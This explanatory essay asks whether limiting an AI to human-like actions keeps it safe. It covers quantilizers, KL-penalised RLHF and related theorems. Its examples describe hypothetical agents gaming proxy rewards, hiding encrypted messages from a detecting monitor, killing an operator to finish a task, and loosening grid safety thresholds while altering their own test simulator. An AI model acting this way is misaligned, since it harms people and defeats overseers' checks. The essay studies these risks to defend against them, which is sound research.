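# Can ordinary-looking actions stay safe when a far better predictor chooses them?

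## The idea of limiting an AI to ordinary actions

Limiting an AI to ordinary actions is a proposal from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm. An ordinary action is one that a human in the same position might plausibly take, such as sending an email or buying some shares. The AI may use all its intelligence to choose its actions, but it may choose only ordinary ones. People seldom know which of their everyday acts will set off a disaster. The chief worry about the proposal is that a *better predictor*, an agent that foresees consequences humans cannot, might know, and could then do great harm through ordinary actions alone.

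Designers typically give an AI a score to maximize, and the score leaves out most of what they care about. The proposal responds to this old problem. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor for a 2016 workshop, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market. An AI told to reduce cancer rates might spread another fatal illness, since people who died of that illness would not live long enough to develop cancer. Nobody can write a rule against every such plan. But hardly any human would carry one out, so a designer who cannot list everything that matters can rely on human behaviour, which already reflects a good deal of it.

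Taylor's design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of actions, with each action weighted by how likely a human is to take it. MIRI describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a short reference entry, treats it as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. An AI that only copied people would be simpler, but no more useful than the people it copied. Under this proposal, a cleverer AI adds value by choosing among human actions differently from a human, and any danger would come from that same difference.

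### What "ordinary" can mean

"Plausibly take" could refer to at least three tests. Consider an AI that handles someone's office correspondence. Its designers might allow only actions that are *probable under human behaviour*, by estimating how often office workers do each thing and ruling out what office workers almost never do. They might instead write an *approved list* beforehand, with actions such as confirming meetings and forwarding invoices. Or they might have a person inspect each action before it takes effect and allow only what that person finds *acceptable*.

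The tests' results differ more than one might expect. Office workers often claim to have read documents they only skimmed, so this lie is probable, but an inspector who recognised it would stop it. A handwritten apology to every customer is improbable but acceptable. An approved list may permit actions that nobody has taken for years.

*The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a forum essay, describes a version of the probability test. One AI writes a solution to a problem, aiming only for a better-than-even chance that a judge will accept it. A second AI, with more computing power, estimates how likely it is that a human wrote the solution, and the first AI tries to raise that estimate. The essay compares this to a human posing as a chimpanzee. A steel spear or a neatly tied cord would give the human away, but a sharpened stick would pass. The analogy is good, and it also shows the test's weakness.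 A human might leave a sharpened stick in a particular spot for reasons no chimpanzee could follow, and nothing about the stick would reveal those reasons.

Readers of the essay found a less fanciful version of the same problem. The AI could encrypt a message with a stranger's public key and hide it in the least significant digits of an image's colour values, where the second AI would see only random noise. One commenter concluded more generally that changing a distribution in one way that matters takes far less computation than checking for every way someone might have changed it.

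Inspection has problems too. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* warns that the output most likely to make a judge press the "approve" button may be full of lies and manipulation. A commenter was nevertheless more hopeful about approval than about imitation, reasoning that AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways, so making them copy people could greatly reduce their performance.

For the worry about prediction, the most important difference between these tests is whether they can limit how often the AI takes an action. A list or an inspector only approves or rejects single actions, and the AI may take an approved action every time. Human probabilities also show how often people take each action. A designer can use them weakly, by requiring that each action be one people sometimes take, or strongly, by requiring the AI to take each action about as often as people do. An assistant that sends all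 its emails at 5:43:07 p.m. meets the weak requirement but fails the strong one.

### Safety that rests on ignorance

Suppose a worker wants a colleague to approve a budget and will send the request within a window of about seventeen minutes late in the afternoon. The window contains 1,024 seconds, and each is an equally normal time to send it. The colleague is driving home. At 1,023 of those seconds, the phone would chime and do no harm, but at the remaining one the colleague would glance down just as a cyclist swerves, and hit the cyclist.

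A human who sends the email at an arbitrary moment causes the accident about once in a thousand tries. A predictor that knows which moment will cause the accident, and is choosing actions to cause it, succeeds every time. Its email is still ordinary, because people do send emails at that moment. Any sensible list of permitted actions would include sending a budget request in the late afternoon, and an inspector who read this one would see only a polite question about money.

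The example shows that the proposal depends on an unstated premise, that the person or system acting cannot foresee which ordinary acts will cause harm. Human conduct serves as the standard of safety because it has a fairly good record, which comes partly from good will, law and custom, and partly from this ignorance. People choose a harmless-looking act that ends badly only by chance. Even someone who wanted to injure the colleague would not know how to do it by timing an email, and would have to do something like tamper with the brakes, which is improbable, on nobody's approved list, and alarming to anyone who sees it. Humans who intend harm therefore tend to act strangely, which is a large part of why ordinary acts are good evidence of safety. Ordinary acts are much weaker evidence when a better predictor chooses them, because it could carry out the same intention without doing anything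 strange.

### Measuring the departure from human behaviour

A few definitions let us state how far an AI has strayed. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a trusted human, or a model of one, would take each available action. In the email example, it assigns 1/1,024 to each second. A *base policy* gives such probabilities after any history of earlier actions and events. If the worker sends one email a day and chooses the second just as carelessly each time, regardless of what happened on earlier days, the base policy gives any particular pair of seconds on two successive days a probability of about one in a million.

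The *likelihood ratio* of an action is its probability under the AI divided by its probability under the base distribution. For the predictor that always picks the fatal second, that second has a ratio of 1 ÷ (1/1,024) = 1,024, and every other second has a ratio of zero. Taylor proved that a cap on this ratio also caps the expected harm. *Bits of selection* are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. The fatal second has 10 bits, because halving 1,024 options ten times leaves one.

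*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the AI acts:

KL = Σ P_AI(a) × log [ P_AI(a) / P_base(a) ]

The sum runs over all actions *a*. The predictor that always picks the fatal second has a KL divergence of 10 bits, or about 6.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Because KL divergence is an average, it can be fairly low even when the predictor's behavior is dangerous. Suppose a predictor aims for the fatal second on half its tries and otherwise picks at random like the human. Its KL divergence is only about 4 bits, but it causes the accident on slightly more than half its tries.

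A *proxy reward* is a measurable goal that designers give an AI as an approximation of what they want. The correspondence assistant might earn one point for every approval that arrives within a minute. If the driver taps "approve" in time and then hits the cyclist, the assistant still earns the point.

### What harm requires

Ordinary actions will do more harm when an AI chooses them than when humans do only if three conditions hold. The AI must have a goal that favours the harm or ignores it. It must have the foresight to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, or at least to find actions that tend to accompany harm. It must also have enough choices for its selection to make a difference.

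An assistant that ignores harm is less dangerous than one that aims at it, though the difference can be small. If accidents are unrelated to the proxy reward, an assistant that ignores them will pick the fatal second about as often as a human does, however well it predicts. But suppose that at 64 of the 1,024 moments the driver would be in heavy traffic and would approve the budget without reading it, and that the fatal second is among those 64. An assistant whose goal is quick approvals, and which can predict when it will get them, chooses among the 64. Its accident rate is one in 64, sixteen times the human rate, although it never aimed at an accident. The stock-market agent in MIRI's example is dangerous in this way, since some profitable trades may also be the ones that bring a market down. An assistant with the same foresight whose goal also penalizes accidents would avoid the fatal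 second every time and be safer than the human.

The number of options limits how much the assistant can raise the probability of any one of them. If the human was equally likely to send an email at any of four moments, the assistant can make one of those moments at most four times as probable, however good its foresight. But ten emails with four possible moments each allow 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and picking out one of them takes 20 bits. Even then, the choice is dangerous only if some available sequence leads to disaster. If the colleague's phone is switched off, the assistant could have a million moments to choose from and still find nothing to exploit.

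Even partial foresight raises the risk. A predictor that can only narrow the fatal second to a 32-second span, and picks at random within it, causes the accident once in 32 tries. This is 32 times the human rate, with 5 bits of selection, half of what perfect knowledge would give.

On world events such as elections, wars and company results, AI forecasters in late 2026 are about level with the best humans. The cleanest comparison is from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that the professionals as a team beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, a gap well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took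 the top four places in the latest round. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting firm, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first place and four others in the top ten of the summer Metaculus Cup, a looser competition, in August, while it was still running. ForecastBench, a standing test, also shows near parity. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, against 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for an ordinary human. That result is less reliable because the superforecasters answered in 2024, on different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical method for comparing the two sets grows less reliable with time.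 *Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, adds that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, without their usual discussion and updating, and that some AI systems may be repeating prediction market prices.

An AI that matched the best human forecasters would still know far less than the AI in the email example. On ForecastBench, both the humans and the machines score closer to 50, which is what answering "50 per cent" to everything earns, than to 100, which is what perfect foresight earns. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, where the Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). As Harford points out, someone would get 68.9 by giving a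 probability of 68.9 per cent to each of a list of events that all then happened.

Forecasters in these contests also predict whether something will happen, whereas an AI choosing an action must predict what will happen *if* it takes that action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, more accidents may follow emails sent at rush hour only because more people are driving then, in which case sending the email at another time would not prevent any. To measure forecasts of cause and effect, the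 institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

However, contest scores are a poor upper limit on the danger. A contestant has to answer whatever the organisers ask, but an agent can pass over the thousands of actions whose results it cannot foresee and take one whose result it can. A predictor with mediocre average scores may therefore still predict well enough to be dangerous in the few cases where it chooses to act.

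## Quantilizers: sampling from the better human-like actions

Taylor first described the quantilizer in 2015. The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, a utility function that scores their results (usually a proxy reward), and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It estimates the expected utility of every action and ranks the actions from best to worst.
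2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, and stops when the total reaches q.
3. It discards every action below that point.
4. It picks at random among the rest, in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that falls within the top q. With q = 1, the agent imitates the human. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among things humans sometimes do. The correspondence assistant that chose among the 64 moments of quick approval was a quantilizer with q = 64/1,024, or 1/16.

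For the stock-market agent, suppose the base distribution covers the trading plans of human traders, and one plan in a million would make a fortune by crashing the market. A maximizer that found this plan would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten thousand tries, and the rest of the time would choose another plan from the most profitable 1%.

### The guarantee and its proof

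Write P(a) for the base probability of an action, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for the harm it can be expected to do that the utility function leaves out. The harm is zero or positive, and the designer need not know anything else about it. If an action lies wholly above the cut-off, Q(a) = P(a)/q. At the cut-off Q(a) is no more than that, and below it Q(a) is zero. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

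Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a).

The left side is the expected harm under the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm under human behaviour. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth therefore causes at most ten times the human's expected harm, and one that picks from the top hundredth causes at most a hundred times. The correspondence assistant reached this limit exactly, with q = 1/16 and sixteen times the human accident rate.

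Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal for a designer who wants harm to rise at most 1/q-fold, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. Under that requirement, no action may be more than 1/q times as probable as under human behaviour, since all the harm might lie in that one action. The way to get the most expected utility under this cap is to raise the best action's probability to its limit, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does. A designer who knows only that human behaviour seldom causes the hidden harm cannot do better.

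*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. But an agent that searched for the most extreme apple might end up choosing only among bad ones.

*Best-of-n* sampling, a cruder method common in practice, has nearly the same guarantee. It draws n candidates from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return only an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an action at least once in n tries is at most n times its base probability, so n takes the place of 1/q. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also gives a limit on the KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.3 nats for n = 75. It notes that the method's ability to find a rare exploit depends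 on the exploit's base probability and on n.

### What a better forecast changes

The proof holds however well the agent predicts, because better prediction changes the ranking of actions but not the cap. With q = 0.1, even a predictor aimed at causing the accident that can identify the fatal second must pick at random from roughly 102 seconds, so it causes the accident about once in 102 tries instead of every time. For a single choice, this addresses the worry about better predictors.

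But the cap has to hold *given what the predictor knows*. Suppose the fatal second changes unpredictably from day to day, and an AI predicts it each day and sends its email then, causing an accident every time. Over several years, its emails would be spread evenly across the window, like a human's, so an auditor comparing overall frequencies would find a likelihood ratio of about 1 for every second. But given which second was fatal each day, the ratio is 1,024.

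The condition that protects people is therefore that Q(a | w) ≤ P(a | w)/q for every possible w, where w stands for all the hidden facts. The proof then works separately in each state of the world. Averaging over those states preserves the inequality, so harm from any cause rises by a factor of at most 1/q. A true quantilizer meets this condition when the human's choice does not depend on w, because the quantilizer uses its knowledge only to rank the actions and still samples from the human probabilities. An AI that only reproduces human statistics in the aggregate may not meet it.

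### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent chooses repeatedly. If each choice can be up to 1/q times as probable as under human behaviour, a particular sequence of T choices can be up to (1/q)^T times as probable. With q = 0.1, that factor reaches a million after six choices. If a human would make some disastrous combination of six choices one time in a million, the guarantee no longer rules out the quantilizer making it every time.

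The guarantee is lost, but that doesn't mean disaster is likely. The risk grows by the full factor only if the harmful choice falls in the agent's top tenth at all six steps. If the harm is unrelated to the utility function, a harmful action makes the top tenth only about one time in ten, which on average cancels the tenfold increase in probability it gets when it does. The risk then stays near one in a million. It rises towards the limit only if the steps that the disaster requires also rank highly under the agent's utility function.

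Many harms do not compound. If each email separately carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises each risk to at most one in 100,000, so the total risk from six emails is at most six in 100,000. Harms can compound only when they depend on the combination of choices. Taylor's example is a trading AI that buys or sells one Google share every minute, where the base distribution makes either equally likely. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the result is a catastrophe, even though no single trade was more than twice as probable as under the base distribution. Taylor did not expect a quantilizer choosing each trade independently to write such a program, but the example shows that a designer cannot safely assume that harms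 add up.

The compounding disappears if the agent quantilizes over whole plans. Taylor shows the difference with an agent that names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, when humans would name them uniformly at random. Let q be 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each number separately, both are above 0.875. Humans produce such a pair one time in 64, so any harm peculiar to those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes the pair, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as probable. It also earns less, about 1.67 on average against 1.875. (A human would earn 1.)

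The loss is small with two choices and severe with many. An agent that quantilizes a whole plan has log₂(1/q) bits of selection in total, or about 3.3 bits when q = 0.1, whether the plan has two steps or two million. The safety guarantee then holds for a task of any length, but the agent may have only a slight advantage over a human on a long task.

### Kwa's tower of bricks

A deliberately simple model by the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa shows that insisting on success anyway can have alarming results. An AI must build a Lego tower by placing N bricks in N consecutive steps, with a human operator present. At each step it can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or press a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button to p = 10⁻²⁰ at each step. Normal and wobbly bricks each have probability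 1/4, and doing nothing has nearly all of the remaining half. Training for capability then ensures that the AI always finishes the tower. Kwa represents this by conditioning the original probabilities on success, which amounts to quantilizing with q equal to the original chance of success.

Suppose first that the tower can use either type of brick. Pressing the button gives the AI no lasting advantage, and the operator survives with probability 1/(1 + 2p)^N. The tower would need about 35 billion billion bricks before the operator was more likely than not to be killed.

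Now suppose that the operator is clumsy and will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only one option in four keeps the tower standing, and the chance of finishing without a killing is (1/4)^N. Once the operator is dead, the AI can use either sort of brick, so about half its options succeed at every later step. An early killing therefore makes success much more probable, by a factor that doubles with each additional brick. Adding up the possible times for the killing gives, to a very good approximation,

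odds of a killing, given success ≈ 4p × (2^N − 1).

The probability of a killing is about 4 per cent with 60 bricks, about 60 per cent with 65, and over 99.9 per cent with 75. To keep the operator of a 1,000-brick tower alive, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no training could plausibly do.

These figures are consistent with Taylor's theorem. The original chance of finishing a 75-brick tower is about 10⁻⁴², so by demanding success the designer has in effect set q to 10⁻⁴². The theorem then guarantees only that harm rises at most 10⁴²-fold, which is worthless. If the designer had fixed q at 0.01, the operator would have been quite safe, but the AI would almost never have finished the tower.

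Kwa obtained similar results when the operator knocked the tower over only some of the time, when the AI could kill only on its first turn, and when the task was a maze with a shortcut that involved killing. The model leaves out human oversight and any detail about how an AI forms its goals, and Kwa calls it more interesting than directly worrying. Killing is dangerous in the model because it opens up more ways to succeed at every later step. Kwa expects the same of other acts that increase an AI's power, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers. Pressing a murder button is not an ordinary action, but the same arithmetic would apply to an ordinary-looking act that gave the AI more freedom later.

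Building another AI might be such an act. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI argued, when it announced Taylor's paper, that it would be bizarre for a human to hand the decision to a maximizer, so a quantilizer would probably avoid doing so. This argument works if the base distribution describes office workers, but less well if it describes AI researchers, because building a powerful optimizer may be part of their job.

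### When to quantilize, imitate or optimize

A low-risk agent that merely imitates people may be better than a quantilizer, and in some settings a plain maximizer may be too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which of the three has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden effects of actions.

Carey defines a *robust reward problem* by a set of actions, an explicit reward U that the agent knows, a set of possible implicit rewards I, and a distribution D of human demonstrations. The implicit reward represents everything the designer cares about but left out of U, and an action's true performance is U(a) + I(a). The agent never learns I, only that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k for some number k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the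 instructions must at least show it in the demonstrations. A strategy's guarantee is its performance under the worst implicit reward for which the demonstrations are adequate.

Suppose hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but never good. This is Taylor's original setting, and here a q-quantilizer has a guaranteed performance of

E_Q[U] − k/q,

where E_Q[U] is its average explicit reward. An unrestricted optimizer has no guarantee at all, because the action it settles on might have unlimited hidden harm. The best value of q depends on how much the explicit reward improves towards the top of the ranking. Let k be 1, and suppose that human actions earn 10 on average, the top half 14 and the top tenth 18. The guarantees are 9 for imitation, 12 for q = 0.5 and 8 for q = 0.1, so moderate quantilizing wins. If the top half earned only 10.5, its guarantee would drop to 8.5, and the designer would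 do better to imitate.

If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, quantilizing loses its advantage. The demonstrations might look adequate only because one human action does enough unseen good to make up for unseen harm in all the others. A quantilizer that discards this action is left with only the harmful ones. The best guarantee then comes either from optimizing fully and accepting the worst possible harm, or from copying the human exactly, depending on how large that harm is compared with k.

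When hidden effects can be hugely good or hugely bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to choose between two equally qualified applicants. Through a chain of events nobody can foresee, hiring one would save a million lives and hiring the other would lead to a million deaths. The expected effect of the employer's choice is zero. An agent that picks the wrong applicant 60 per cent of the time causes an expected net 200,000 deaths. Taylor's theorem still holds, since the expected harm has risen only from 500,000 to 600,000 deaths, a factor of 1.2. But the expected benefit has also fallen by 100,000 lives, and the theorem does not limit lost benefits. Taylor raised this problem in 2015 when discussing butterfly effects, in which trivial acts have vast consequences.

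Carey thought this last case was the realistic one for a general-purpose autonomous AI, whose actions could affect the whole future. A narrower task might fit Taylor's assumption, provided that the AI does not make large unseen benefits rarer. Whether any task is both narrow enough and important enough is an open question that the mathematics cannot settle.

### Experiments with learned behaviour

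Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a misleading explicit reward. In Mountain Car, a car has to leave a valley and reach a finishing line quickly, but the explicit reward was for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey subtracted a penalty for this trick when measuring true performance. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the explicit reward. The full sets contained 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

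In all three tasks, the quantilizers outperformed agents trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the explicit reward. Those agents scored well on the reward but badly on the real task. For example, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.

Quantilizers compared much less favourably with plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the hidden effect could only be harmful, and quantilizing did not help there. One reason may be that the theorem assumes an agent that samples exactly from the right distribution. A neural network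 trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples only approximates that distribution, and a smaller q leaves fewer examples to learn from.

More recent work on best-of-n sampling supports the general idea of moderate selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true reward can change as selection grows stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, true reward peaks at some intermediate strength of selection, and selecting more strongly than that distorts the output for no gain.

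*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports experiments on AI models that control robots. A separate verifier scored 75 candidate actions, and the robot chose one at random, with a preference for high scores. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some settings of the preference raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very weak preference lost most of the gain. Unlike a quantilizer, this rule weights candidates by score and has no cut-off, but the reason for using it is similar: the more candidates an agent compares, the more likely it is that the top candidate's score is too high.

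### Where the human probabilities come from

All these guarantees cap harm at a multiple of the harm in the base distribution, so they depend on that distribution being safe. Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything a careful person might do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay, proposes taking them from a language model trained on human text. The designer prompts the model to describe how a good person would carry out the task, draws many answers and keeps one of the best.

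The essay describes two dangers in drawing more answers. The model may portray increasingly capable people, who are less like the ones whose record we trust. It may also occasionally portray something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If one answer in a thousand comes from such a character, and those answers score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will choose only those answers. A commenter on the essay thought this second danger was by far the more important problem, and that the statistical trade-off between power and safety was minor compared with the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with.

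A very accurate model of humans causes the opposite problem. It might predict that a person in a given situation will almost certainly take one action. Suppose it gives that action a probability of 99 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the combined probability of all other actions from 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent, so at least 90 per cent of the time it will do what the human would have done. A less accurate model would leave more actions to choose from, but the extra variety would come from the model's errors, not the person's range of behaviour.

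One suggested remedy is to vary circumstances that should not matter. The designer could ask what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just come to mind, and use the resulting spread of actions as the base distribution. This is reasonable, since many of the plans a person doesn't choose never came to mind. But it can go wrong when the circumstance does matter. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket should not decide as if the room were warmer than it is.

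The base distribution also has to reflect what the human would have noticed. A worker who knows that a colleague is driving might well wait to send an email. If the model of the worker lacks this information, it will predict that people often send emails at such times, and the quantilizer will sample from the behaviour of someone less well informed than the person it is supposed to resemble. The designer must therefore include everything that makes the human's choice safe, while omitting enough of what determines that choice to preserve some variety. Nobody has given a general rule for deciding what to include and what to omit.

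### Kosoy's work on sequential decisions

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, found a way to quantilize over many steps without the compounding, at the cost of an assumption about harm. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states in which the chances of moving to the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Kosoy assumes that each state carries some unknown penalty, and that the total harm is the sum of the penalties for the states the AI passes through, with later ones counting for less. The AI then chooses the policy that maximizes

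expected reward − η × the largest value, over all states s, of Z_AI(s) / Z_base(s).

Here Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, again with later time counting for less, and η represents how large the unknown harm might be. The AI's penalty for departing from the base policy depends on the state whose frequency it has increased the most. If it visits no state more than twice as often as a human would, its expected harm is at most twice the human's, even over thousands of steps.

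Kosoy proved that, with the usual exponential discounting of the future, such a policy can choose actions based only on the current state. It generally has to randomize, whereas an ordinary optimal policy does not have to. Kosoy also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it, so quantilizing in this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

However, Kosoy's method protects against harms only if a manageable description of the current situation can capture them. In Taylor's trading example, no single trade is harmful, and the catastrophe depends on the whole record of a million trades. The states would have to include that record, which has 2^1,000,000 possible final versions. The largest ratio would then be the ratio for a whole sequence of trades, so it would again compound across trades.

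In a later design, Kosoy has the AI work in short stretches, with the user's own behaviour as the base policy. In each stretch, the AI aims for a situation where the user would report a high probability of eventual success. If the user acting alone would corrupt this judgement with probability ε, an AI that quantilizes with fraction φ does so with probability at most ε/φ, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes at most one in 10,000 when φ is 0.01. Because the AI aims only at the user's opinion at the end of each stretch, it has no distant goal of its own to pursue through a series of human-looking steps. The design therefore depends heavily on whether the user's estimates are sound.

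A reader asked Kosoy whether it was limiting to let the AI do only what the user might do. Kosoy replied that it obviously was, but that safety required the limit. Kosoy added that quantilizing served only to prove that some safe and useful strategy exists, and that an AI free to look for others under the same safety constraint might find better ones.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by studying agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer has conveyed a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acted at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted.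 A superintelligent agent with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Making a quantilizer more capable also takes more computation. The straightforward way to run one is to draw about 1/q samples and keep the best, so 10 bits of selection take about a thousand samples and 20 bits take about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably gain more by using the computation for a larger model.

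Choosing q remains a matter of judgement, and *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering it may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Suppose designers will accept a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster and believe that humans doing the same task cause a disaster one time in ten million. They can then set q to 0.01. If humans actually cause a disaster one time in 10,000, the same setting allows a one-in-100 chance.

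## Language models held close to a model of human behaviour

Developers of language models seldom quantilize, but many use a related restraint. They start with a *base model*, a network trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Given any text, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so developers can use it as a base policy without having to write one by hand.

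The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then practises producing answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward. A language model that pursues it without restraint tends to end up writing nonsense that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty:

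adjusted reward = score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the base model or a version of it further trained on example answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular restraint of its kind in RLHF as of 2026. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that training on problems with checkable answers follows different practices.

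Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that the penalty will not reliably restrain a very capable agent. The title paraphrases the instruction developers hope to convey with the penalty. The paper was presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

### What a KL budget buys

The penalty is easiest to understand as a limit on the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy. If an event has probability p under the base policy, making it certain requires at least ln(1/p) nats. A one-in-a-million event takes 13.8 nats. Ten nats are enough for an event of about one in 22,000, and 20 nats for one in 485 million. Choosing the fatal second in the email example takes 6.9 nats, so with a limit of 20 the assistant could cause the accident on two separate days and have almost enough left for a third.

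An agent that settles for less than certainty pays much less. Raising an event's probability from p to s costs at least

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

Raising the one-in-a-million event to an even chance takes a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, and a single nat is enough to raise it to about 9.5 per cent. A quantilizer that kept every action within one nat, a likelihood ratio of at most 2.7, could raise it only to 2.7 in a million. KL divergence is so much more permissive because it averages the log-likelihood ratio over actions instead of limiting it for each one.

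The total divergence of a long text from the base model is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. Even a seemingly strict average of 0.02 nats per token allows 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the agent need not spread them evenly. It can copy the base model for 990 tokens and use all 20 nats on the other ten. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

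### Close to the model, far from the human

In practice, a budget measures an agent's distance from a model of people. Distance from an actual trusted person would be more reassuring, and the two distances can differ without limit. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. By the usual measure of a predictor's quality, KL(human ‖ model), this error is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the model, which many budgets would allow, but its divergence from the human is infinite because the human never takes that action.

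Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives an even simpler case. Their agent copies the model exactly, so its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the human is still infinite. Training allows this because it heavily penalises a predictor for giving too little probability to things people do, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things they never do. A sensible predictor also wouldn't set those probabilities to zero, because a limited number of examples can't establish what people would do in a new situation.

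### What an agent can do after something new happens

The paper's main theorem shows how much an agent could gain from this leftover probability. It concerns an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that might be producing the human's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. As actions come in, weight shifts towards the programs that predicted them, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. No computer could run this procedure in full, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded learning from examples.

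The theorem also uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let U be the agent's utility function, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

KL(π ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits.

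Here ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far, and d is a fixed allowance for the code that searches for a good plan. (The published statement divides the sum by log 2, which makes it looser than the proof requires.) The third term can be kept small even though the probability of a long history is a tiny and complicated number, because v can vary and so one can round the product down to something simple. Rounding to a power of two loses at most half the value, and even if the history had a probability of 2^−1,000,000,000, the exponent would take only about 30 bits to write. Each further bit of precision halves the loss.

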